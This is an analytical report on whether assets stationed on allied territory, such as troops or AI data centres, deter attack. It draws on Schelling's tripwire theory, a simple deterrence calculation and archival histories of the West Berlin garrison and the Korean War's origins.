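# Do assets stationed on allied territory deter attack? From West Berlin to AI data centres

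## How stationing assets abroad is meant to bind a protector

Extended deterrence means preventing an attack on another country by threatening to respond on its behalf. The United States has practised it in Europe and Asia since the late 1940s, and has seldom relied on the threat alone. It has also kept soldiers, aircraft and nuclear weapons on the territory of countries it protects. In this report, the patron is the protecting state, the host is the country whose territory it uses, and the rival is the state that might attack either of them. A host is a treaty ally if it has a mutual defence treaty with the patron, and a partner if it does not.

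Some of these deployments are large enough to slow or defeat an invasion. Others are far too small for that, but their supporters argue that an invader would have to kill the patron's soldiers, and the patron could then hardly stay out of the war. A tripwire is a force or asset that is too weak to stop an attack, but that the patron places in the expectation that an attack on it would bring the patron into the war.

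American companies now build data centres in countries that the United States protects, and fill them with compute, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. These data centres may make their hosts safer, as a garrison would, if rivals expect any attack to bring in the United States. If rivals don't expect this, the host has an expensive building within range of their missiles and no added protection. The theory behind this question was developed in the first two decades of the Cold War, when the assets stationed abroad were soldiers.

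### Why a promise to fight abroad is hard to believe

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, or that American missiles would hit Russia if Russia attacked France. The United States had the same army and missiles in both cases, but the credibility of its threats differed, meaning how far others believed it would carry them out. A state doesn't need to say that it will defend its own territory, but when it threatens to fight for an ally's, it has to overcome the suspicion that it will change its mind if war comes.

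The suspicion is reasonable even when the promise is sincere. Schelling noted that governments have bluffed, but have also made threats in earnest and changed their minds when the moment came. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) adds three reasons why the problem became acute for the United States after 1945. No world government could force a state to keep its word. Voters might refuse to support a distant war, as many thought they had in the 1930s. And nuclear weapons meant that keeping a promise could lead to national destruction. The Eisenhower administration faced this last problem with "massive retaliation", the policy that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced in 1954, under which even minor aggression against an ally might bring general nuclear war. If the Soviet Union had tested the threat, Washington would have had to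 choose between its own destruction and abandoning the ally, and Moscow could guess that it would abandon the ally.

### Giving up the choice

If the problem is that the patron can choose whether to fight, one remedy is to remove that choice in advance. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, mentioned two ways of doing so: stretching a tripwire across the enemy's path, and making the fulfilment of a threat a matter of national honour and prestige. His later chapter explains the mechanism with the example of an army burning a bridge. An army with a bridge behind it can retreat, so its enemy may keep advancing in the hope that it will. Once the army has burned the bridge, it can only fight, and the enemy must decide whether to start a clash that neither side wants.

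A tripwire applies the same idea to an alliance. The patron puts troops where an invader cannot avoid them. An invasion kills or captures some of them, and the patron's leader must then either fight or accept a public humiliation. If the humiliation is damaging enough, fighting becomes likely. The rival foresees this and does not invade. Nearly every writer on the subject uses the example of the small Western garrison in West Berlin, but Schelling saw the same reasoning in the American decision to station Army divisions in Europe in peacetime. Officials told Congress that the troops would leave the Soviet Union in no doubt about American involvement. On Schelling's reading, the troops helped to create the intention to fight as well as advertise it, because a Soviet attack would overrun more Americans than Washington could accept seeing defeated, and so would draw it into the war whether it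 wished to fight or not.

The patron is bound largely by its reputation. Schelling argued that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise Soviet leaders would not believe that it would react in another. This also limits how many such commitments a patron can make. If Congress had passed a solemn resolution for every small territory it wanted the Soviets to leave alone, the resolutions would have lost their value.

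A host can also bind its protector through where it stations its own troops. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, who led the Nationalist government on Taiwan, moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland from which evacuation under fire would have been extremely difficult. If attacked, those troops would have had to fight, and Schelling thought the United States would probably have had to help them. American officials might have preferred not to have that commitment. The danger for a protector is entrapment, in which a commitment draws it into a war it would have chosen to avoid.

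In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling thought it too simple to ask whether a tripwire works, because the rival faces "a more complicated range of probabilities" than certain success or certain failure. The useful quantity is therefore the response probability, which is the chance, as the rival sees it, that the patron will answer an attack with force.

### The basic vocabulary

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two main ways a government can show that it is serious, tying its hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands by making it more damaging to back down later, as when a president vows on television to defend an island. It sinks costs by spending resources now that it cannot recover whatever happens, as when it mobilises troops. Both can persuade a rival, because a government that did not care about the island would be less willing to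 run the risk or spend the resources.

The televised vow binds through audience costs, the penalty a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for failing to carry out a threat or promise. The president who lets the island fall may lose the next election. The term goes back to Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which treats a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, while the cost of backing down grows. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff.

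Real deployments usually mix the two kinds. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) gives the example of a nuclear base that the United States builds in a country it wants to defend. The construction is a sunk cost. Guarding and maintaining the weapons and paying specialists add yearly costs, which Quek calls instalment costs. He estimates these at roughly $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads, based on projected spending per operational warhead across the whole American arsenal. In his experiments on how people judge signals, sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs all made a commitment more believable when the cost was high, but a low cost did no better than no cost, a finding that bears on small deployments of any kind.

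A commercial data centre fits this scheme awkwardly. It may cost far more than a nuclear base, but a company builds one because it expects to recover the money from customers. The spending is good evidence that the company thinks the host is a safe place to do business, but much weaker evidence of whether the patron's government would go to war there.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops ties hands as well as sinking costs, because it raises the chance of winning if war comes and so makes fighting more attractive to the state that mobilised. A tripwire adds almost nothing to that chance because it is too weak to affect the battle, so it has to bind the protector through grief, anger, honour and reputation.

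Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example with mines and anti-ship missiles along the host's coast. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as bombing the rival's ports. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) describes denial as aimed at the aggressor's military forces and punishment as aimed at the civilian things it values. A tripwire offers hardly any denial; it is meant to make the larger response from forces elsewhere believable.

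A rival can best counter such deployments with a fait accompli, seizing its objective so fast that the patron must choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger war. Argentina tried this in April 1982 when it occupied the Falkland Islands, but Britain sent a fleet to retake them. A tripwire makes a bloodless seizure harder, but it cannot hold the ground until help comes, and the patron's leaders may then have to attack a dug-in enemy to avenge the dead.

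### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that a base deters attack are usually making three claims: that the base would oblige the patron to respond, that the rival believes this, and that the belief changes what the rival does. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The evidence for a patron's obligation to respond lies in what patrons have done after someone struck their forces or property abroad, and in how much room they left themselves beforehand. Reiter thinks they leave a great deal. In his account, governments dislike tying their hands because being dragged into the wrong war would be so damaging. They prefer to sink costs, which shows seriousness but leaves them free to stay out. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a signatory stay out, and that none of Truman,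 Eisenhower and Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe to bind himself.

Reiter disagrees with Schelling less than it seems. Schelling also thought that deterrence usually fails because the rival spots an option that the patron neglected to get rid of. They differ over how often governments actually get rid of their options, and Reiter does not claim that a patron with tied hands would fail to deter. A leader's motives also don't settle what happens afterwards. A garrison that a president sent for some other reason might still trap his successor, much as Quemoy came close to trapping Dulles, who held in 1958 that the United States could not safely give up under pressure an island it might have been happy to see lost in 1949.

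A patron can be fully determined to fight and still fail to convince its rival. In late 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let them occupy the whole country. Schelling wrote that the Americans either missed the warning, misunderstood it or did not believe it. They kept advancing, and China did fight. A state can also make a threat it may be unable to carry out. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin. Schelling supposed that Khrushchev may have had no missiles that could reach Washington at the time. Finding out what a rival believed requires its own records, such as intelligence estimates or minutes of meetings.

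The effect on the rival's conduct is the hardest to establish. Years of peace around a garrison may mean that it deterred an attack or that the rival never meant to attack. Evidence that the rival prepared an attack and dropped it because of the garrison would be much stronger, but historians rarely find it. A rival that expects the protector to respond may still attack, because it wants the territory badly enough or expects to win before help arrives. Or it may leave the base alone and apply pressure somewhere the base does not protect.

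### When an asset helps and when it makes things worse

A short calculation shows how the asset can work in either direction. Let B be what the rival gains by a successful attack on the host, and C what an armed response by the patron would cost the rival. Let q0 be the response probability when the patron has no asset there. An attack on the host pays when

B > q0 · C

Now the patron stations an asset. The response probability becomes q1, which ought to be higher. The rival also gains something by destroying or capturing the asset itself, apart from anything it wants from the host. Call this the added target value, A. An attack on the host now pays when

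B + A > q1 · C

Before the asset arrived, the rival could expect to gain B − q0 · C from attacking. Afterwards it can expect B + A − q1 · C. The asset makes attack less attractive only if the new figure is the lower one, and that happens only if

(q1 − q0) · C > A

The extra punishment that the rival expects must outweigh the extra prize.

As an invented example, suppose that the host is worth 20 to the rival, that the rival would lose 100 if it met an armed response, and that it puts the chance of a response at 0.15 without the asset. The expected loss from attacking is 15, so the expected net gain is 5. Now suppose there is also an asset whose destruction is worth 10 to the rival.

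| Response probability with the asset (q1) | Rival's expected gain from attacking | Effect of the asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15 | Attack much more attractive |
| 0.20 | 10 | Attack more attractive |
| 0.25 | 5 | No change |
| 0.28 | 2 | Attack less attractive, but it still pays |
| 0.30 | 0 | Rival indifferent |
| 0.40 | −10 | Attack no longer pays |

Below 0.25, the asset gives the rival more reason to attack, and at 0.25 it makes no difference. Between 0.25 and 0.30, the rival has less reason to attack than it would without the asset, but still enough to go ahead. Above 0.30, the asset prevents an attack.

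An asset can even endanger a host that was safe. If q0 is 0.22 and the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss from attacking is 22 and the gain is 20, so the rival leaves the host alone. An asset that raises the response probability to 0.28 raises the expected loss to 28, but also raises the gain to 30. Attacking is now worthwhile for the rival, even though the patron's commitment has become more credible.

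For a company of infantry, A is close to zero, since killing a hundred soldiers brings a rival little beyond the ground they stood on, and any increase in the response probability is an improvement. This is probably why writers on garrisons could mostly leave A out. When the assets are worth destroying for their own sake, the response probability has to rise by more than A/C before the host gains anything. That threshold is low if the response would be terrible for the rival, because C is then very large. But such a response would usually be terrible for the patron too, so the rival will doubt that the patron would choose it, which is the same problem massive retaliation had.

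The condition assumes that the response would cost the rival the same with or without the asset, but a patron that had lost its own citizens might hit harder. It also assumes that the rival gains its prize whether or not the patron responds, which is fair for a tripwire but wrong for an armoured division. Finally, it covers only an attack on the host. If a strike destroys the asset and leaves the host's territory alone, B drops out.

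### Assets that could have stayed at home

Schelling noted that a country can bring its weapons home, but not the foreign territory it protects: "Quemoy cannot be made part of California by moving it there, but weapons can." Some strategists of his day argued against putting all of America's strategic weapons at sea, in space or in foreign countries, because an enemy might attack them there without fearing the response that an attack on American soil would bring. Schelling thought they had a point. If American bombers flew from an allied country during an Asian war and the enemy struck their bases, he wrote, the United States would almost certainly not respond as it would to a strike on bases in Hawaii or California. For the same reason, an attack on Soviet missiles in Cuba was less risky than an attack on missiles in the Soviet Union, even though Russians owned and manned the missiles in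 Cuba.

The argument does not settle where weapons ought to go, since a patron may prefer to keep them abroad so that they do not draw fire on its own cities. But it does identify a drawback of moving chips to an ally, which is that an attack on them there would bring a weaker response, even if the move makes the patron somewhat more likely to defend that ally. Writers on garrisons had less reason to consider this drawback, because a garrison has to be in the host country to do its work, while chips can do the same calculations in the patron's own country.

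### Five features that separate one asset from another

How far a given asset raises the response probability, and how much it adds to the prize, depends largely on five things.

- Whether people would die. Dead soldiers or civilians put pressure on a leader that wrecked equipment may not, and a tripwire in the classic sense depends on them.
- Whether the asset lies in the path of an invasion. An invader has to fight through a battalion on the border road. It can drive past an installation on the far coast, and the patron can then treat the invasion and the installation as separate matters.
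- Whether the rival can strike the asset alone from a distance. If a missile or drone can destroy it, the rival can collect A without invading anyone, and the patron faces a smaller provocation and an easier decision to do little.
- Whether a treaty covers it. A defence treaty gives the patron a formal reason to respond and a reputation to lose if it does not, though Reiter's finding about flexible language applies to every such treaty. A partner has no such text to point to.
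- Whether the patron can replace it. If new equipment can arrive within weeks, the rival gains little by destroying the old, which lowers A, but the patron also has less reason to go to war over it. An asset that would take years to rebuild raises the prize and the stakes together, and the condition above turns on which of them rises more.

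## West Berlin, 1948 to 1961

After the Second World War, the victorious powers divided Germany into four occupation zones and Berlin into four sectors. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone, which became East Germany in 1949. The American, British and French sectors formed West Berlin, which bordered East Berlin on one side and East German countryside on the others. The main road to West Germany ran through about 180 kilometres of communist territory.

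About 2.2 million people lived in West Berlin. Some accounts of the garrison put the population at 900,000, which is far too low. A table in the source collection German History in Documents and Images lists 381,000 refugees from the East in West Berlin in 1961, or 17.3 per cent of the population, which implies a total of about 2.2 million.

Schelling counted 7,000 American soldiers in the city and 12,000 Allied soldiers in all, or about one Allied soldier for every 180 inhabitants. These soldiers could not have held the city, because they had nowhere to retreat to and reinforcements would have had to fight their way along the road or fly in over Soviet forces. At a White House meeting on 5 March 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower estimated that opening the land routes by force would take three to four corps, well over 100,000 soldiers, because keeping even one highway open would also require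 seizing a good deal of land on either side (*Memorandum of Conference with the President*, 1959, published by the CIA).

### Why a hopeless garrison might be enough

The soldiers had arrived in 1945 as occupation troops, and Schelling explained only later how they might deter an attack. He asked what so few could do against the Red Army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that West Berlin had an exact boundary with Western troops inside it, and was so small that Washington could not have dismissed the loss of a few streets as a border incident. Soldiers under attack there could not withdraw with dignity, so they could only fight or surrender. Either outcome would have damaged the American reputation on which Washington's other promises depended. Schelling believed that Soviet leaders stayed out because they could foresee this.

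In Schelling's account, the threat protecting Berlin was that an attack would start a process neither side could be sure of stopping, not that it would bring nuclear war the same day. Washington had never specified its response. It would presumably try to hold the western sectors, then to throw the attackers out if they broke in, then perhaps to reconquer the city, and at some point the fighting would be about more than Berlin. This threat was easier to believe than massive retaliation, because no president would have had to choose national destruction in a single decision.

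The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1961 that the purpose of a tripwire is to implicate nuclear powers outside the continent "by means of something stronger than a treaty contract", since nobody needs one to find out that an army has crossed a border. In Berlin the troops and the treaty were hard to separate. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO, covered attacks on its members' occupation forces in Europe, so it applied to an attack on the garrison even though West Berlin was not a member's territory in the ordinary sense.

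### The blockade of 1948–49

The Soviet Union first put serious pressure on the city in June 1948, when it stopped road, rail and canal traffic to the western sectors after the Western powers introduced a new currency. It left the garrison alone and closed routes that the garrison and the city depended on, but where no Western soldiers stood in the way.

General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy up the autobahn. President Harry Truman's government preferred to supply the city by air, along corridors that the four powers had agreed in writing in 1945. Truman also moved B-29 bombers to Britain, though these could not carry atomic bombs. A convoy would have forced the Americans to decide whether to shoot their way past a roadblock, whereas the airlift left Soviet commanders to decide whether to shoot down unarmed transport planes, which they never did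 as a policy. Reiter adds that they also did not try to create a risk of accidental war by flying dangerously close to Western aircraft. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The garrison thus failed to prevent the blockade and did little to end it. It may still have limited the methods Stalin was willing to use. Schelling's argument would explain such restraint, but so would the simpler explanation that Stalin wanted to change Western policy in Germany and thought hunger would achieve this.

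### Khrushchev's deadline, 1958–59

George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, note that Berlin saw no major crisis for almost ten years after the blockade ended. Then, on 27 November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to make progress on a German peace treaty and on turning West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". If they did not, he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and give it control of the transit routes.

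On 10 November 1958, the day he first announced his intentions in public, Khrushchev explained them in private to the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka. The historian Douglas Selvage translated the Polish minutes of their conversation in *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*. Gomułka said he took the aim to be "liquidating the western part of Berlin". Khrushchev replied that it was not so simple and that this was only the beginning of the struggle. He said the Soviet Union would stop observing the agreement on Berlin's status and recall its military commander. East Germany's premier would then ask the Americans and British to leave, and the Western powers would have to deal with his government whenever they wanted to reach the city. Selvage concludes that Khrushchev's central goal was to make the West recognise East Germany as a state.

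A Polish minister, Stefan Ignar, said the policy was right as long as it would not cause a war. "War will not result from it," Khrushchev answered. He expected tension and a Western economic blockade, during which the Soviet Union might have to feed West Berlin. He thought the nuclear danger would restrain the West, saying that the Soviet Union now had the hydrogen bomb and that its missiles could hit America directly. He misjudged France, predicting that its president, Charles de Gaulle, would not actively support West Germany. France took the hardest line of the Western powers.

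American leaders were meanwhile trying to decide what to do if East German guards stopped a convoy. In January 1959 they had settled on sending a small probe along the road. If force stopped it, they would rally world opinion while preparing for general war. At the 5 March meeting Eisenhower complained that this plan was not clear enough. He disliked a proposal for a naval blockade in the North Sea because it would work slowly, while Berlin "would very quickly shrivel". He also thought that once any military action began, it was nearly a matter of general war.

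By a later meeting that March, the planners nevertheless had in mind starting with a local operation of about one reinforced division, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if this was not enough, they had better shift to some other course. Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, remarked that the fat would then be in the fire. A division was far short of the three to four corps that Eisenhower thought necessary to open the road, so its main use would have been to find out whether the other side was prepared to fight.

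The allies did not agree on what was worth fighting for. One question was what to do if East German officials insisted on stamping the convoys' papers, which would imply that their state existed. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, thought the British would not go to war over a rubber stamp, while the West Germans called accepting it the start of a slippery slope. A garrison could make it very dangerous to storm the city, but it did not settle how the allies should respond to smaller challenges like this.

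The deadline passed without a treaty or a war. Khrushchev withdrew and renewed it twice more before he dropped it in October 1961. In between, at a drunken New Year's Eve party in Moscow, he threatened the American ambassador with nuclear war if Allied troops did not leave Berlin, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Showdown in Berlin*.

### The Wall

Khrushchev renewed his demands when he met President John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. He told Kennedy he would sign the treaty in December if the United States refused an interim agreement. According to a CIA account, the East German leader Walter Ulbricht soon afterwards publicly warned the West to negotiate with his government over the access routes or risk "interruptions". Ulbricht's more urgent problem was that his citizens were leaving in large numbers through West Berlin.

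On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the border around the western sectors and began to build the Wall. The Western powers protested but left it standing. Kennedy said that "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war". The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes Khrushchev as relieved at first and then increasingly delighted. On 16 August he began manoeuvres that simulated a war over Berlin and for the first time included battlefield missiles with nuclear warheads. In October, after a dispute over the movement of Allied personnel, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at the Checkpoint Charlie crossing until Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to pull them back.

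Schelling's explanation for the Wall fits his theory. The West's commitment to the western sectors was inescapable because its troops were standing in them. Its commitment to Berlin as a whole was vague, and Soviet leaders could expect the West to choose the more lenient interpretation if it had a choice. He thought East Germany might not have built a wall if the United States had somehow obliged itself to knock it down. The garrison protected the western sectors and very little beyond them, and the communist governments got most of what they urgently needed without entering them.

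### Whether anyone planned to attack

Schelling had no access to Soviet files. Many have since opened, and they support his account less than one might expect. They contain no sign that Stalin intended to invade West Berlin in 1948, or that Khrushchev did in the 1950s or early 1960s. In the Soviet and East German discussions that scholars have examined, officials worried about the East German economy, the refugees, Western recognition and whether to close the access routes, but they did not discuss invading West Berlin, even as a contingency. In June 1959 Khrushchev said privately that it was not worth pushing the West to the wall just then, saying he did not want to appear to be seeking recognition for East Germany.

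On this reading the garrison deterred no invasion, because nobody was planning one. The garrison could still explain the lack of plans, since officials seldom meet to discuss things they already know are too dangerous. But there would also be no plans if the Soviet Union had no interest in seizing the city, so anyone who credits the garrison needs other evidence.

Some evidence comes from the measures that Soviet leaders did consider. Ignar supported the 1958 ultimatum on the condition that it would not cause a war, and Khrushchev made a point of telling him that it would not. In the summer of 1961, Warsaw Pact officials debated how the West would react if they closed the border, and whether they could deter NATO. Officials who worried about the Western reaction to a barrier on their own side of the line can hardly have thought it safe to kill 12,000 Western soldiers. This partly supports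 Schelling, but they feared war with the United States and its allies in general, and in the minutes that Selvage translated, Khrushchev never names the garrison as what would trigger it.

If Soviet leaders wanted the city and only fear held them back, we would also expect them to have discussed seizing it as their fear declined. Khrushchev believed the balance had moved in his favour since 1953, and he did become bolder, but he used deadlines and threats to the transit routes. This is only weak evidence against Schelling, because a leader can feel much safer than before and still not safe enough to attack American troops.

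Khrushchev pushed most stubbornly for the Western troops to leave. In a *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, he objected to the American position that they would stay as long as West Berliners wanted them, saying it could sound like an ultimatum. The troops may have bothered him because they represented the West's legal rights in the city, which stood in the way of East German sovereignty, or because he could not absorb the city while they were there. Papers showing what he intended for the "free city" after they left would help to decide between these explanations. Gomułka evidently assumed that the free city would not last, and Khrushchev did little to contradict him, replying that this was only the beginning.

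The strongest evidence on deterrence would be a Soviet military study of seizing West Berlin in peacetime, with a note explaining why it was rejected. Such a study would most likely be in the post-war operational papers of the Soviet General Staff, which remain largely closed to researchers. Exercises like the one of August 1961 are a poor substitute, because an army may rehearse a war over a city even if its government does not want to start one.

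American confidence that the garrison deterred the Soviets does not prove that it did. In a WGBH interview, Schelling recalled taking part in Berlin war games. Players on the American side tended to assume that the Soviets would not dare to annihilate the garrison, because the United States would then have to retaliate in a way that might get out of hand. Players on the Soviet side preferred to send East German troops against the Americans. All of the players were Westerners guessing at Soviet thinking, and they already shared the theory that the games might have tested.

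Even if fear did keep the Soviet army out, the garrison may have added little to that fear. An attack is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds the harm from a response multiplied by the probability of that response. If nuclear war would have done the Soviet Union a thousand times as much harm as West Berlin was worth, a response probability of just over one in a thousand would have been enough to outweigh the prize. Soviet leaders might have put the chance that high even without the garrison, because American presidents had so often promised to defend the city. The peace in Berlin therefore doesn't establish whether the garrison made an American response nearly certain or hardly affected its likelihood.

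The records better support the narrower claim that, through three crises, Soviet leaders chose methods that did not require firing on Western soldiers and, when they could, left the other side to fire first.

### A patron that tries to protect its tripwire

Berlin is also the main test of Reiter's argument that patrons avoid tying their hands. In his account, Washington saw during the crises of 1958–59 and 1961 that soldiers' deaths might drag it into an unwanted war, so it acted to make those deaths and escalation less likely. More generally, he argues that a state that fears being trapped by its own troops will remove them.

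The American documents of March 1959 partly support him. Eisenhower's advisers spent much of their time on how to keep control of events. Herter explained that arming the first convoy was meant to put the responsibility for using force on the other side, and McElroy planned to send cameras along to record what happened. Eisenhower showed "some shock" at the idea of moving another division to Europe, and McElroy had opposed adding 7,000 men there. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Twining sided with the president against the service chiefs because he believed modest steps would be enough to make the Soviets back away.

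The most delicate question was what to do about soldiers' families. Twining wanted to stop sending dependents to Berlin at once, and Eisenhower conceded that this would leave fewer people to evacuate later. But the next day the president told congressional leaders that he was not planning to evacuate anyone for the moment. According to a record of that meeting, also published by the CIA, Representative Carl Vinson promised that the United States would not give an inch, and warned that bringing the families out would have a serious effect on world opinion. The families' presence showed that the United States expected to remain. Removing them would have put fewer Americans in danger if war came, but it might have looked like the first stage of leaving.

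Evacuating dependents might equally have looked like preparation to fight. In July 1961 *Newsweek* published what it said were proposals by the Joint Chiefs, which the CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961) summarises. They included evacuating dependents from France and West Germany, sending another division to Europe, partly mobilising the reserves and demonstrating an intent to use nuclear weapons. These proposals were not an attempt to avoid a commitment. A rival who sees families leaving cannot tell from that alone whether the patron is about to give way or fight.

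The American soldiers stayed in West Berlin. Nobody proposed withdrawing them at the White House meeting of 5 March 1959, or at the one later that month where planners discussed sending a reinforced division. A week after the border closed in 1961, Kennedy sent a battle group of about 1,500 men down the autobahn to reinforce the garrison. This fits poorly with the view that a frightened patron removes its tripwire, although 1,500 men were too few to change the military position and Kennedy took no action against the Wall. American leaders kept the commitment that the garrison represented while trying to avoid any incident that would force them to act on it.

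This suggests that a rival can get round a tripwire by applying pressure in stages, such as a stamp on a document or a closed road, which gives the patron time to move its people out of danger before anyone has died. The patron may not get them out in time. Herter said that the families would leave the minute the road was blocked, but some in the room doubted that they would still be able to get out.

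## South Korea, 1949 to the present

In Korea, Soviet thinking can be compared before and after American troops left. No such comparison is possible for Berlin, where the Western garrison stayed until 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea, a former Japanese colony, along the 38th parallel in 1945, and by late 1948 each half had a government that wanted to rule the whole. The last American combat troops left the South at the end of June 1949, and the North invaded on 25 June 1950. The North's leader, Kim Il Sung, needed Soviet weapons and Soviet consent, so the comparison depends on how Stalin judged the Americans before and after they left. Scholars can now read many of Stalin's exchanges with Kim and with Soviet diplomats.

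### Stalin's refusals

Kim led a delegation to Moscow in March 1949. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes of the Conversation between Comrade I.V. Stalin and a Governmental Delegation* (1949) record a meeting on 5 March that dealt mostly with loans, a railway and cotton. Near the end, Kim mentioned that American troops were still in the South, and Stalin asked how many. Kim said up to 20,000, and the Soviet ambassador, Terentii Shtykov, estimated 15,000 to 20,000. Kim put the South's own army at about 60,000, and Stalin jokingly asked whether Kim was afraid of it.

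Both American figures were probably much too high, because the US Army had by then cut its force to one reinforced regiment of roughly 7,500 men. But deterrence depends on what the rival believes, and Stalin had heard that the force numbered 20,000.

On 7 March, Kim asked Stalin to approve an invasion of the South, in a conversation that the historian Kathryn Weathersby quotes at length in *Should We Fear This?* (2002). The notes of 5 March contain no such request. Kim argued that the North's army was stronger and that guerrillas and ordinary people in the South would help it. Stalin refused, saying that the North did not have overwhelming superiority, that American troops were still in the South and would "interfere in case of hostilities", and that the Americans would have more reason to step in if the communist side broke the Soviet-American agreement on the 38th parallel. He told Kim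 to wait for the South to attack first and then counterattack.

The first reason is about the balance of forces, and the other two are about whether the United States would join the war. Stalin did not say whether he feared the American soldiers for their own fighting ability or because their presence would bring in more American troops.

When Stalin heard in April 1949 that American troops would leave South Korea, he concluded that Washington wanted to free the South to attack the North. He didn't see the withdrawal as an invitation to invade. He ordered his officials to avoid any provocation and to dismantle a Soviet naval base in the North, so that a war would not draw the Soviet Union in. He had misread the Americans, who, according to Weathersby, delayed the withdrawal several times because they feared that the South would collapse. They also warned its leaders that if they marched north,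 the American advisers would leave and the aid would stop. Still, Stalin's mistake suggests that garrisons can restrain the host as well as protect it, which the theory of tripwires leaves out. A rival may therefore feel less safe when the troops go.

By August Kim was arguing that the 38th parallel had lost its meaning now that the Americans had left. In September he proposed a limited operation to seize the Ongjin peninsula, on the west coast just below the parallel, and some land to its east. Before deciding, Moscow sent its embassy a list of questions. In *Telegram from Gromyko to Tunkin at the Soviet Embassy in Pyongyang*, Gromyko (1949) asked, among other things, whether there were American troops in the South and what the Americans could do if the North attacked.

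Grigorii Tunkin replied as the embassy's senior diplomat while Shtykov was not handling the matter. Tunkin (1949), in *Telegram from Tunkin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, reported 500 American advisers by official count. According to unconfirmed intelligence, there were 900 advisers and 1,500 soldiers and security officers. Kim and his foreign minister expected the Americans to send Japanese and Chinese soldiers, provide sea and air support, and have their advisers organise the South's defence. Tunkin thought the Americans would do more than they had done in China, where their side had just lost the civil war, and would use all their strength to save the South's president, Syngman Rhee. He advised against even the limited operation because it would probably grow into a long war, giving the Americans time to act.

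On 24 September 1949 the Soviet Politburo found the North unready to attack and told it to build up the guerrilla movement in the South (*Politburo Decision to Confirm the Following Directive to the Soviet Ambassador*, 1949, Wilson Center Digital Archive). In October Stalin rebuked the Soviet ambassador, Shtykov, for letting the North Koreans raid across the border. The historian Kim Donggil (2011) counts 48 requests to invade that Stalin had turned down by the end of December 1949.

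### What changed in early 1950

On 30 January 1950 Stalin told Kim that he was ready to help, provided the operation was not too risky. Kim spent most of April in Moscow and left with Stalin's approval. A Soviet summary of the talks, which Weathersby reproduces in full, gives Stalin's reasons. The communists had won in China and could now spare troops for Korea. The Americans had left China without daring to fight the new government. The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb and a treaty of alliance with China. Information from the United States also suggested that "the prevailing mood is not to interfere".

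Stalin still wanted Kim to think again about whether the Americans would intervene, and he would not let the war begin unless China's leader, Mao Zedong, endorsed it. Above all, he wanted the war to be fast, so that neither the South nor the Americans would have time "to come to their senses". Kim promised victory in three days.

In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, Poast and Reiter (2021) argue, mainly from the Korean case, that a force deters if it can stop or slow an attack, and so shift the local balance of power. A tripwire force, which is too small to do either, deters very little, because an attacker who expects to win before help arrives may think the patron will accept the result. In their account, Stalin vetoed an invasion in 1949 because the American contingent was large enough to make a quick conquest unlikely, and approved one in 1950 because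 only a tripwire force was left.

Stalin's insistence on speed fits this well, but the timing of his decision fits less well. The American force fell from a supposed 20,000 to at most 2,400 between March and September 1949, yet in September Stalin again refused, even though the proposed operation was much smaller. He changed his mind between then and April 1950, while the garrison hardly changed. The North's army did change. In September it had 97,500 men, 64 tanks and 75 aircraft, by Tunkin's count. In early 1950 Stalin agreed to equip three more divisions, let Kim spend the following year's credit at once, and accepted an order for arms worth well over 100 million roubles. If the local balance decided the matter, Soviet deliveries that winter probably shifted it more than the departure of an American regiment had the summer before.

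The competing explanation is that Stalin came to doubt that the United States would defend South Korea. The usual evidence is Secretary of State Dean Acheson's speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 12 January 1950, which left Korea outside a "defensive perimeter" running through Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines. Critics, including Eisenhower, later accused Acheson of signalling to the North that it could invade.

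The Soviet papers offer little support for this version. Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, found only one that mentions the speech, a record of Mao's conversation with the Soviet foreign policy chief Vyacheslav Molotov on 17 January. They called Acheson's remarks on China slander and did not bring up Korea. On the same day a drunken Kim complained to Shtykov that thoughts of unification kept him awake, but he did not mention the speech either. He seems to have believed, from a mistaken newspaper report, that Acheson had put the South inside the perimeter. However, a former Soviet official told interviewers decades later that Stalin had studied the speech carefully and that it had affected his thinking.

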